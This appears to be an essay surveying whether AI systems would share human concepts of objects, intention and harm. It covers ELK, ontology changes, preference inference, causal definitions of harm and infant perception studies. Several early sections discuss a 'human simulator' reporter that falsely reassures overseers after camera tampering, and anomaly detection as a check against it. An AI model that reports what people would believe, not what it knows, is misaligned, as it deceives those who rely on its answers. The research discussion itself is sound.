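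With two yes-or-no variables, the possible mistakes are easy to count. In every training case that people label correctly, *D* and *L* are equal. Four different functions of *D* and *L* fit all of those labels:

| What the reporter computes | Diamond there, looks there | Diamond gone, looks gone | Diamond gone, looks there | Diamond there, looks gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* (direct translator) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
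| *L* (human simulator) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| *D* and *L* | Yes | No | No | No |
| *D* or *L* | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Two of the four give false reassurance when the diamond has gone but seems to be there, which is the case the owner built the reporter for. (The third function is a mistranslation, but a fairly safe one.)

Better labels rule out some bad reporters, but not all of them. Christiano and colleagues consider asking a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results herself. Suppose there are a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer now gets the wrong answer, but one that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred, gets it right. That reporter still fails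 if the AI later uses an attack based on physics that no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but explaining what the predictor has learned may take far more computation than learning it did.

The natural abstraction hypothesis matters more for another of Christiano and colleagues' proposals, which is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only the definitions of a few concepts in the predictor's terms. The penalty therefore favours the translator as long as those definitions are short. Christiano and colleagues object that they could be very long if the predictor works with low-level physics, because the translator would have to define atoms in terms of fields, molecules in terms of atoms and solid bodies in terms of molecules. But if the diamond is a natural abstraction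 that the predictor computes by default, its definition is short and the objection is much weaker.

This is probably the best reason to think that naturalness helps training select the right reporter. But the predictor may also have a compact model of human beliefs, particularly if people often appear in its footage. A human simulator could then use that model instead of containing its own.

A penalty on computation can even favour the function "*D* or *L*". Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if he can do so undetected. When he tampers, it is already certain that no one watching will notice a theft, but still uncertain whether he will steal the diamond. A reporter penalised for computation can stop there and report that the diamond is safe.

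None of this shows that ordinary training would select a bad reporter. Christiano and colleagues look for any conceivable situation in which a proposal fails, and Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case. The reader who raised the general worry suspected that the problem would be easy to solve for "diamond" and much harder for "human values". His guess, which only experiments can settle, was that training might favour whichever concept a network represents more strongly, since the update to a connection is proportional to the activity feeding into it.

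### Too many candidates

*Take 4* of Charlie Steiner's *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar* (2022) discusses a broader version of this problem. Plans that rely on natural abstractions fail if there are too few of them, and Steiner argues that they are also in trouble if there are too many. People have many ways of talking about one another, and several of these include something called "human values". If one of these concepts is natural, it seems just as plausible that nearly all of them are, and they may even shade into one another. The structure of the world would then rule out most of the wrong concepts, but people would still have to choose their examples very carefully to single out the right one.

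A reply to the essay argues that naturalness comes in degrees. On this view, a concept is more natural the more strongly efficient learning algorithms favour it, and the more simply efficient models of the world can represent it. An AI system would probably use the most natural version of a concept, so the many other versions might not matter much. But the reply also tentatively suggests that the most natural version of human values differs somewhat from the values people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. A commenter objected that this seems to concede the point, because the system would then learn something other than what people wanted.

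"The diamond is still there" could also mean several things: that this particular stone is there, that a stone of the same quality is there, or that something looks right on camera. If someone swapped the diamond for an equally good one, the first reading would be false but the second would still be true. For a system that learns only from footage, the third may well be the most natural, and ranking concepts by naturalness would then favour the wrong one.

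Still, there are far fewer versions of "diamond" than of "human values", and their differences are easier to describe. Steiner suspects that the abstractions a learner cannot do without are ones like "discrete object", and that human values are much further from this core.

### When physics changes

So far the predictor's ontology has stayed the same. In *Ontology identification*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers what happens to a goal about diamonds if the ontology changes. He imagines an agent meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He chose diamond because it seems to have a precise definition: carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and the agent's model represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6. The agent can then count the type-6 objects with exactly four type-6 neighbours.

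Then the agent discovers nuclear physics, and its new model has no basic objects of type 6. The common-sense fix is to redefine carbon as any atom whose nucleus has six protons. Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding and says nobody has a general formula for it.

An agent that could consider only universes made of classical atoms would instead explain the results of quantum experiments by concluding that its camera images came from an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, that was simulating quantum physics. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer. Even the sensible redefinition leaves some questions open, such as whether to count carbon-14, which has the same six protons and forms the same bonds but has two extra neutrons. The old definition doesn't settle this.

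This problem is serious for an agent that defines diamonds by what they consist of, but less so for the owner of the vault, who cares about one stone in one place. The stone's position summarises its distant effects equally well whether it consists of atoms or of quantum fields, which is why people could keep track of diamonds long before they knew about either. Yudkowsky similarly hopes that, in a rich enough language for describing causes, the best model of the world might already contain a category for diamonds. He offers this as a direction for research, and adds that the agent would still need a way to find that category each time its model changed.

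*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay hosted by the University of Chicago, makes a similar distinction. It predicts that theoretical concepts will become alien as AI systems improve, but that perceptual ones such as "this diamond" mostly will not. We have replaced the physics of the ancient Greeks but not their concept of a dog, and there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. This argument applies only to a system that has already learned to pick out the right thing. The essay also raises the concern that new concepts could suddenly break a reporter that used to work. Yudkowsky expects agents to find more efficient ways of representing diamonds long before they find new physical laws, so this could happen without any discovery in physics.

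De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes an explicit method for carrying a goal across such a change. An ontological crisis, in his terms, occurs when an agent adopts a new ontology in which its original goal may not be well defined. His method is to find a map *φ* that assigns to each state *s* of the new ontology a probability distribution over the old states *t*. The agent can then value a new state by averaging over the old ones:

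*U*_new(*s*) = Σₜ *φ*(*t* | *s*) *U*_old(*t*)

To choose *φ*, de Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction and adjusts the two together until each ontology can simulate the other. If you translate a state, predict the result of an action and translate back, you should get nearly the same prediction as you would without translating. The two ontologies should also predict similar sensor readings.

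In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. It can see when it is at either end, but the locations in between look alike. The best map from ten runs of the search matches the old ends to the new ends exactly, so the agent still values only the right-hand end. The middle of the new corridor corresponds to the old second location with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496.

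The same map works less well for a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second location from the left, it would now assign a value of 1 to the second location and about 0.5 to the third. Unlike the original goal, this one has no sensor reading of its own. A diamond and a perfect fake also produce the same readings, so a map between ontologies could distinguish them only by how they respond to actions. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. Its main attraction is that it depends on how states behave rather than what they consist of.

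### Gliders and the usual cause

*Finding gliders in the game of life* (Christiano, 2022) uses an even simpler world and a different approach to finding objects in it. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are alive or dead, and fixed rules determine each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that, in empty space, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. In the paper's example, scientists who know none of this have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on such a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors fired independently, A would fire and B would follow exactly 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps, but this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that something travels from A to B, and they train a model that predicts the readings well.

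Christiano looks for the reason why the model predicts the correlation between A and B, whereas searching for natural latents would mean looking for a variable that makes them independent. Suppose the model works by filling a grid at random and running the rules. If we crudely treat all cells as independent, we predict no correlation. A better argument adds that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance, that nothing gets in the way, and that the glider then passes A and B. This gives a rate of about 0.004%, which is too low but still forty times the rate by chance. To find out whether a glider caused a new pair of readings, the scientists check whether the steps of that argument happened.

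This approach handles a perfect simulation better because, even if a screen reproduces every pixel of the usual footage, the real diamond does not cause those pixels. It also avoids the problem of a predictor that never computes what is behind the screen, since the owner only needs to find that the usual explanation for the footage no longer holds, and does not need to locate the diamond.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to strawberries and concludes that even an atom-for-atom replica does not count as one, because its colour, seeds and flavour go together as a result of copying, not for the usual reason. He first thought this was a bug but came to think it was exactly right. If the same is true of diamonds, whether a diamond is the same one depends partly on its history, which a summary of its present shape and position leaves out.

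The method's weakness is that it may reject real gliders. A glider gun is a pattern that produces gliders one after another. The explanation requires gliders to arise by chance at the start, so the method flags the gun's gliders as anomalies even though they are real. If the AI protected the diamond in an entirely new way, the method might flag that too. Christiano says an anomaly detector could be useful but would not solve ELK. He hopes to avoid the problem by identifying the glider as the latest common cause of both readings, regardless of how it formed, but he is not sure this will work.

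The method might also flag everything. Every new case has some feature that was rare in training, and an explanation restricted to cases without that feature still covers almost all of the training data but not the new case. Christiano suggests ways to forbid such restrictions, such as working from a single explanation and considering only parts of it, but has not shown that they work.

The case for physical objects as natural abstractions still helps with diamonds, which are so stable that one kind of cause explains nearly all genuine footage of them. But it does not establish how much that cause can change in a new situation before the owner should stop trusting the footage.

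## Intention and harm: concepts whose boundaries may depend on the observer

A diamond's location does not depend on anyone's opinion, but it is less clear that the same is true of what a visitor intends or whether a guard harms her. If people draw the boundaries of intention and harm partly to suit human minds, a very different mind could know every physical fact about the vault and still not identify the same intentions and harms that people do.

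### Electrons, actions and effort

In a 2024 essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth's best guess was that the two disagree because Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky had earlier written that the way an AI thinks would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". If so, a faithful translation of a human concept into the system's ontology might not exist, or might be too long for engineers to instil precisely enough. Wentworth said he would find a 99% probability of doom reasonable if natural abstraction basically failed. He put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10–20%.

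Yudkowsky's reply was less sweeping. He expects an AI's concepts to overlap noticeably with ours when they only help predict the natural world, and he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap for concepts about possible actions. (A gap in a fence, for example, is a way out for a cat but not for a person.) He expects the least overlap for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". An AI may have nothing like effort, so it might sort problems by how well seven different methods work on them and have no general notion of ease. But he added that this concept may be general enough for an AI to have a counterpart. He considers human values and corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to accept correction) heavily reflective.

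When someone in the discussion asked for clear examples of reflective and non-reflective concepts, the answer listed "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not. Marriage shows that a concept can depend on human minds in general without being reflective. Marriages could not exist without people and their customs, but whether a particular couple is married does not depend on the mind of whoever asks, and a visitor from another planet could find out from the register.

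This led another participant to wonder why human values should count as reflective, since a zoologist can describe what a species values. One answer was that many human values concern the person's own experiences, such as pain, or control over their future. A robot that only wants less blue in the universe has no such concerns. But one person's pain is part of the environment for everyone else. A further participant pointed out that anyone can restate a reflective concept by referring to facts about the speaker, and that someone who studied intelligent aliens could learn what they find easy to understand without consulting his own mind.

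For a machine, then, "easy for people to understand" is a fact about the outside world, just as marriage is. People can judge it with little effort by asking themselves how hard they would find something. A machine without a similar mind needs a model of human psychology. Yudkowsky's distinction is therefore best taken as a prediction about the resources a machine needs to learn that model, which it will learn only if the model helps it enough.

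### What a predictor of people needs

Representing what people want would probably help an AI system make predictions, because human behaviour depends on what people want and affects much of what the system has to predict. One participant in the discussion argued that people pursue goals consistently enough that asking what someone is trying to achieve is an efficient shortcut to predicting their behaviour. He also thought, with less confidence, that a predictor would represent what people will come to value after more thought. As he watches his young cousin grow up, he finds it useful to have some idea of what the cousin will care about later.

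Another participant objected that what people pursue in practice differs greatly from the values they profess. The reply was that a good predictor would represent both, because people use their professed values to understand themselves, and this influences what they do. Similarly, it is easier to predict students' mistakes on a math problem if you know the right answer.

This argument has the same form as the one for physical objects, but it is weaker for a system that predicts people much better than we do. Efficiency makes it likely, but not certain, that a system will have a variable for goals.

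Wentworth made a related case in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He conceded that a simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict anything they did, and would in one sense contain their values, but nobody could point to the part that represented those values. The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet real neural networks often represent trees in a simple way, such as by the activity of a single neuron, which Wentworth attributed to the naturalness of the concept. He thought a person's values are roughly like a tree's branching pattern, in that both are properties of natural objects rather than objects themselves.

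At that time he gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values. In a comment in late 2021, he said the 70% had instead been for the natural abstraction hypothesis together with the claim that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions. He raised that estimate to 85% or more, but was less sure whether human values themselves are natural.

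Two neighbours can disagree about whether to fell a tree while agreeing about what a tree is. If the function *V*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) represents how good a person considers a situation, the neighbours can share all the variables *x*₁, …, *xₙ* and still have different functions. Wentworth's later position is about the variables, so it gives considerable support to a plan that requires a machine to know what a person, a tree or an injury is, but much less to one that requires the machine to weigh them against each other correctly.

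### Knowing a boundary and sharing it

An anthropologist can learn which foods a community considers unclean and predict its members' judgments almost perfectly, without considering any food unclean herself. She can represent the community's boundary, but her own concepts divide food differently. Likewise, an AI could model what people call harmful but plan using different categories.

In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, the participant who expected predictors to represent human values saw no particular reason why the system's own values should be related to them in a way we would like. He still thought the representation would make research easier, since someone with good enough tools could read it out. Yudkowsky doubted that machine learning can reliably aim an AI in any direction its builders choose, even if a short translation exists, and he guessed that more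 of the disagreement was about this. Wentworth doubted that guess, because he does not expect machine learning to aim an AI reliably either.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in an essay on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He agrees that a system can know what "harmlessness" means without caring about it. But current systems learn early on from vast amounts of human writing, so they plausibly have the concept before training shapes their motives, and he thinks this makes those motives more likely to involve it. Humans, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so natural selection could not build our motives around it. Carlsmith also thinks a system need not draw the boundary exactly where people do. A program that sorts pictures of cats can be useful even if it classifies some of them differently than we would, and people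 sometimes disagree with each other too. He accepts that small errors could be disastrous in a system that optimises very hard for long-term outcomes. He therefore hopes for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, though he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives for this.

The reporter in the vault might only need to model where people draw the boundary, because its job is to answer their questions. But this makes the danger of a human simulator harder to describe. Whether the diamond is in the vault is clearly distinct from what a person watching would believe. If the boundary of harm depends on people, however, the right answer to "did anyone come to harm?" is partly a fact about human judgement. A good reporter then has to apply the judgement people would make if they had the predictor's information, rather than the one they would make from the footage.

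### One pattern of behaviour, many goals

A predictor that represents what people want has to work it out from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this is impossible without further assumptions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), they describe a person by two unknowns. One is a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation. The other is a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The behaviour itself is a policy *π*, a rule that gives the person's action in each situation. A goal and a planner fit the behaviour if

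*p*(*R*) = *π*

For any behaviour and any goal, some planner makes this equation true. One such planner ignores the goal and always produces *π*. So even someone who could predict a person perfectly could not tell from behaviour alone what that person wanted. If a system acted on a guess, then whatever it did, there would be some possible goal under which it fell short of the best outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

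Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they show that this does not help. Given any pair that fits, a program can run *p* on *R* to obtain *π*, and a few more instructions will turn *π* into a different pair. In one such pair, the person has no goal and just follows the rule. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else. These absurd explanations are at most slightly longer than the shortest one. It is just as easy to reverse a pair without changing the behaviour, so that the person wants the opposite of *R* and always chooses the worst way to get it.

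(The result depends on a reasonable choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest possible code, but they would have to know the correct pair first.)

Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. They call this a conjecture, since nobody can define "reasonable" formally. Their evidence is that human irrationality is very detailed. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's goals and errors would have to include the sizes of such effects. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time.

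The absurd explanations threaten natural abstractions less than they first seem to. The proof assumes complete knowledge of the policy, whereas a real learner sees only some of a person's actions and has to predict the rest. The explanation "he does whatever he does" can't be used to predict anything until someone supplies the policy. If the shortest way to calculate the policy uses a man's desire for money, a program for an absurd explanation has to use that desire too, before it relabels the result. A predictor would then contain a variable for the desire whichever explanation it used. But if Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture is right, the shortest calculation may not use anything that people would recognise as a desire.

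The reversed pair predicts new behaviour exactly as well as the original. It also contains the same information, because anyone who knows *R* knows −*R*. Two learners could therefore use the theory of natural latents to arrive at the same variable and still not know whether the person is seeking it or avoiding it.

Predicting a person's behaviour does not settle which of her actions reflect her goals and which are mistakes. Suppose a woman gives up smoking and lights a cigarette a week later. She may have wanted to stop and failed, or she may have changed her mind. Either account can predict all her future behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, meaning a description of how she turns goals into actions. People usually agree in such cases, and Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by shared "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational.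 Their theorem applies to people too, so people cannot have learned these assumptions from observation alone. A machine can learn from our conversations which explanations we accept, but its builders would still have to give it a reason to treat those explanations as correct.

### A causal definition of intention

Once we know what an agent wants and believes, we can define its intentions fairly precisely. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money. He knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car, although he causes both.

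On their definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it would remove the agent's reason for acting. More exactly, suppose that an agent follows policy *π* and could have followed *π̂* instead. The outcomes *Y* are intended if

*E*[*U* | *π*] ≤ *E*[*U* | *π̂*, with *Y* fixed as it would be under *π*]

where *U* is the agent's utility, and if no smaller set of outcomes would do. (The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which each outcome is fixed, to exclude outcomes that would have happened anyway.)

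Suppose the money is worth 100 to Bob, and he values avoiding the effort and risk of starting a fire at 10. He gets 90 if he starts the fire and 0 if he doesn't. If the insurer were certain to pay anyway, he would get 100 by leaving the garage alone, so he wouldn't start the fire. The payment therefore explains his action. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0, and he would still want to start the fire.

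The same test distinguishes the thief from a courier who carries an identical box through the same door. If another identical box were sure to reach the addressee by other means, the courier would no longer need to deliver his, but the thief would have just as much reason to take the one he is carrying. Intentions are useful to a predictor because they indicate how people will change their behaviour when circumstances change, which a record of past movements does not.

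Under Ward and colleagues' definition, what an agent intends depends on what it believes. In another of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend this, because in his own model of the world the pedestrian and his uncle are different people. To represent his intention correctly, an observer has to represent how Louis divides the world into objects, as well as the events in the street. This would be true even of an AI that divided the world quite differently.

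An observer cannot see Bob's utilities, and different explanations of the same fire produce different intentions:

| What Bob wants | How he chooses | Intended consequences of the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Money, at little risk | He picks the best action | Collecting the insurance |
| To do exactly what he does | He picks the action with the highest immediate reward | None |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed rule | None |
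| The exact opposite of the first row | He picks the worst action | None |

In the last row, Bob's utility is −90 if he starts the fire and 0 if he doesn't. Not starting it is already better for him, even with no outcome guaranteed, so no outcome counts as his reason for acting. The definition makes intention precise, but applying it requires knowing the agent's goals and beliefs, which cannot be determined from behaviour alone.

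Ward and colleagues try to avoid this with a second definition that uses only behaviour: an agent intends an outcome if it acts differently when that outcome is already guaranteed. They tested the language model GPT-4 by having a user with a suspected heart attack ask about chewing aspirin. The model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. By this test, the model intended the user to have an ambulance coming.

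They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it maximises its utility under every possible change to its environment, and if it changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Neither people nor GPT-4 meet these conditions. In another case, the model translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken naively, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence drew its attention to what the text was about.

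People draw the boundary of intention in different places, even when they have full information. Ward and colleagues' definition captures what lawyers call direct intent. The broader legal notion of indirect intent includes side effects that are almost certain, and by that standard Bob did intend to destroy the car. People's moral opinions also affect what they call intentional. An AI could represent everything about Bob's reasons correctly and still have to find out which boundary a questioner had in mind.

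### Two drugs with the same results

Harm requires a comparison with something that did not happen. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They generalise "without it" to any chosen default action. The harm done by an action that leads to outcome *y* is then

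*h* = Σ *P*(*y*\* | what actually happened) · max{0, *U*(*y*\*) − *U*(*y*)}

The sum runs over every outcome *y*\* that the default action might have produced, and *U* measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The maximum prevents cases where the default would have been worse from cancelling out cases where it would have been better.

A variation on their main example shows why this matters. Without treatment, 50 of 100 patients with a disease would recover and 50 would die. Drug A saves 30 of the patients who would have died and kills nobody. Drug B saves all 50 of them but kills 20 patients who would have recovered.

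| Patients out of 100 | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Recover with or without the drug | 50 | 30 |
| Recover only with the drug | 30 | 50 |
| Recover only without the drug | 0 | 20 |
| Die with or without the drug | 20 | 0 |
| Total recoveries with the drug | 80 | 80 |

Compared with no treatment, drug A helps 30 people and harms nobody, while drug B helps 50 and harms 20. Both drugs therefore produce 30 more recoveries than no treatment does, and a doctor who looked only at the number of recoveries would have no reason to prefer either.

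A larger trial would not show how many patients a drug harms. If 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated ones recover, the number in every hundred who recover only without the drug could be anything from 0 to 20. Drugs A and B are at opposite ends of this range. In Richens and colleagues' version, the second drug kills a random 20% of patients. Only half of them would have lived without it, so it harms 10 in every hundred, although the recovery rates are again the same.

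This makes the case for physical objects harder to extend to harm than to the diamond. People can always open the vault and look for the diamond, but nobody can treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated at the same time, so no observation shows directly that a patient belongs in the third row of the table. Two predictors could therefore agree about every patient and every trial but disagree about how many people drug B has harmed, and the theorem about natural latents does not rule this out.

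But a causal model can supply the missing information if it describes how the drug works. Suppose researchers discover that drug B kills only patients with a certain enzyme, and that the same enzyme enables people to recover without treatment. Each death would then be a harm. Richens and colleagues also applied their definition to a published model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, and measured harm relative to not taking it. They calculated that a dose somewhat lower than the most effective one reduces harm by 90% and the benefit of treatment by only 2%. The accuracy of such calculations depends on the model's assumptions about how patients differ.

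Richens and colleagues prove that teaching a system from examples, by penalising deaths after drug B more heavily than deaths after drug A, is unreliable. Their result covers any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the actual outcome. Under mild conditions, the relation between actions and outcomes can change so that the objective favours a needlessly harmful action, one that does more harm than an alternative and is no better for the person overall. This remains true even if the system trains again after the change. The theorem does not show how often such changes occur in practice, but it is a reason to want a system that represents the comparison itself.

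### Compared with what?

So far the baseline has been no treatment, which most people would accept when asking whether a drug is harmful. Now suppose a doctor withholds drug A and gives nothing instead. Compared with no treatment, she has harmed nobody, because that is what her patients received. If drug A is the standard care for the disease and we use that as the baseline, she has harmed 30 people in every hundred. The patients, the drug and the deaths are the same in both calculations.

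More knowledge of biology won't decide between these answers. To choose a baseline, we need a norm about what the doctor owed her patients. Richens and colleagues compare a passer-by who has no duty of care with a doctor who ignores clinical guidelines. If each leaves a dying patient untreated and the patient dies, then intuitively the passer-by fails to benefit the patient, while the doctor does harm. However, the baseline isn't always the expected action. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient dies of an allergic reaction to the drug, we naturally compare this with no treatment, even though the guidelines required treatment. Richens and colleagues give no general rule for choosing a baseline and leave the choice to whoever asks the question.

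Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm differently but face a similar choice. In their definition, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome that is worse for her than a default level of utility, and if some alternative action would have led to a better outcome. They regard disagreement about the default as a feature of the definition. For example, people may agree about all the medical facts but disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life, only because they use different defaults. The same applies when a hospital's AI system misses an operable tumour. The family compares the result with what a human doctor would have found, but the hospital argues that the system is more accurate overall and that only results possible under a policy of using it are relevant.

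The two definitions can disagree even about drugs A and B. Richens and colleagues compare an action with one default action, while *Quantifying Harm* (2022), which develops Beckers and colleagues' approach, considers every available alternative. If the default is recovery and a doctor can choose either drug, the second approach counts drug A as harming 20 people, as many as drug B, because each of the 20 who die on drug A would have lived on drug B. If the default is whatever would have happened to each patient without treatment, the count for drug A falls to zero again. Even the apparently factual difference between the drugs therefore depends on a choice of baseline, though people rarely dispute that choice.

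Judging harm also requires choosing which other events to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, but most people would say the drone harmed them. To explain this, Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that lets us hold some events as they actually were while considering what would have happened without the bombing.

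Richens and colleagues object that Beckers and colleagues' definition counts too much as harm. In their example, an officer does not try to save a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper then shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier. The definition can hold fixed the fact that the second sniper did not fire, and so implies that the officer harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues think that he only failed to help. Their own method handles both examples by letting the questioner decide which causal paths to count, but this adds another choice.

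Deciding whether someone was harmed therefore requires a causal model, a measure of how well off the person is, a default to compare against and sometimes a list of causal paths. The causal model describes the environment, and any capable learner has reason to build one. How well off a person is depends on that person, but other people can study it. The default and the paths depend on what the questioner considers relevant or owed.

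Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can still account for much of the concept of harm. Its general form, a shortfall from some alternative, may well be natural, since anything that makes decisions has to compare what it does with what it could have done. Many baselines are also easy to learn, as marriage is, because guidelines, contracts and laws state them and people's behaviour depends on them. An owner could avoid part of the problem by asking separately whether anyone is worse off than if the system had done nothing and whether anyone is worse off than under ordinary care. But in the dispute about ending a patient's life, people share no boundary for a machine to find.

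### Concepts without a shape

Some philosophers doubt that an outsider could find the boundaries of evaluative concepts. John McDowell gave the best-known version of the argument in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). He argued that the acts people call cruel, for example, need not have anything in common that can be stated without evaluative words. An outsider who didn't understand the concerns that lead people to group these acts together might study a long list of them, described in neutral terms, and still be unable to tell whether a new act belonged on it. Philosophers call this claim shapelessness. If it is true of harm, then harm has no short summary in neutral terms, and the first premise of the inference from objects fails.

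Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn evaluative words from a limited number of examples and then largely agree when they apply them to new cases. If the examples had no pattern that could be described in neutral terms, they argue, there would be nothing to learn. Wentworth argues similarly from how quickly children learn words.

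McDowell's defenders can answer that the children already share their teachers' concerns, so a few examples of cruelty may be enough for them but not for someone who doesn't wince at the same things. However, a machine that learns from human writing gets more than neutral descriptions of the acts. It can also learn which acts make people angry on a victim's behalf, and record this as an ordinary fact about human behaviour. If these facts let it classify new acts as people would, the concept does have a shape, but one that includes human reactions. The features for harm that researchers have reported in language models are relevant evidence. Nothing would lead a system that learned only from the movements of solid bodies to find such a shape.

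The drug example suggests that harm is only partly shapeless. "Recovers without the drug and dies with it" is a neutral description, and it picks out exactly the 20 people whom drug B harms compared with no treatment. Once someone has chosen a baseline and a way of ranking outcomes, identifying harm takes few further value judgments. McDowell's argument applies mainly to the choice of baseline, especially where people have not yet settled on one. For example, when a hospital first lets an AI system prescribe treatment, its staff may not have agreed whether each patient is owed the best treatment the system could find or only the treatment a human doctor would have given.

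## Evidence from infants, languages and human judgement

If physical objects are more natural abstractions than intentions or harm, people should learn about objects earlier, and agree about them more, than they do about what someone intended or whether he harmed anyone. Psychologists have tested parts of this prediction on infants, speakers of many languages and adults, and the results only partly support it.

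### How infants divide a scene

Four-month-old infants cannot say what they see, so psychologists measure how long they look. In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, Kellman and Spelke (1983) showed 16 infants a rod sliding back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. They repeated this until the infants' looking time had halved. Then they removed the block and showed, in turn, a complete rod and a rod with a gap where the block had been. Infants tend to look longer at displays that differ more from what they are used to, so an infant who had perceived a single rod behind the block should look longer at the broken one.

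The infants looked much longer at the broken rod and showed no new interest in the complete one. Another 16 infants, who had first watched the top of the rod move while the bottom stayed still, looked equally at both rods.

In *Principles of Object Perception*, Spelke (1990) reports later experiments in which infants saw a connected object just as strongly when its visible parts differed in colour and texture, as long as the parts moved together. When the parts stood still, a uniform colour and a regular shape did not help infants see them as connected. Three-month-olds treated two touching, motionless objects of different colours and shapes as one. Adults use all of these cues.

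Spelke explains the results with four principles. Objects move as connected wholes (cohesion), move separately from one another (boundedness), tend to keep their size and shape (rigidity), and tend to act on one another only by touching. Spelke (1994) also lists continuity, the principle that a moving object traces exactly one connected path through space and time.

This is close to what we would expect from the theorem about natural latents. When both ends of a rod move together, the position of either end reveals the position of the other, as with the seat and backrest of the chair on the stage. When only the top moves, neither position reveals the other. But the infants use a narrower criterion than the theorem's, which applies equally to a colour that two parts share. Infants can detect colours and symmetry but don't use them to decide where one object ends.

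### Chicks in a world where objects jump

Four-month-old infants have been watching objects since birth, so these experiments cannot separate what infants learned from what they were born with. Researchers can control everything a chick has ever seen. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber whose walls displayed a virtual room. Newly hatched chicks become attached to a moving object and search for it when it goes away.

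In one experiment, eight chicks spent their first four days with an object that never passed behind anything. Then two screens rose from the floor and the object moved behind one of them. All eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen during the first minute. In a harder version, a screen covered the object and then carried it to one side, so the chicks never saw the object itself move. Seven of the eight still searched in the right place.

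Another experiment gave chicks evidence against object permanence, the expectation that an object continues to exist while it is out of sight. Four chicks grew up in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. They saw this happen thousands of times. In the test, they still searched behind the screen where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised in a normal world.

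This result is both encouraging and awkward for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The two worlds were equally predictable, so a system that learned only from the unnatural one should have expected the object at the opposite screen. The chicks did not learn to expect this, so their expectation did not come from the structure of the environment they grew up in. A defender can reply that the expectation evolved over a great many generations in a world where objects persist. That is plausible, but it means the chicks are not evidence about what a learner starting from scratch would find for itself.

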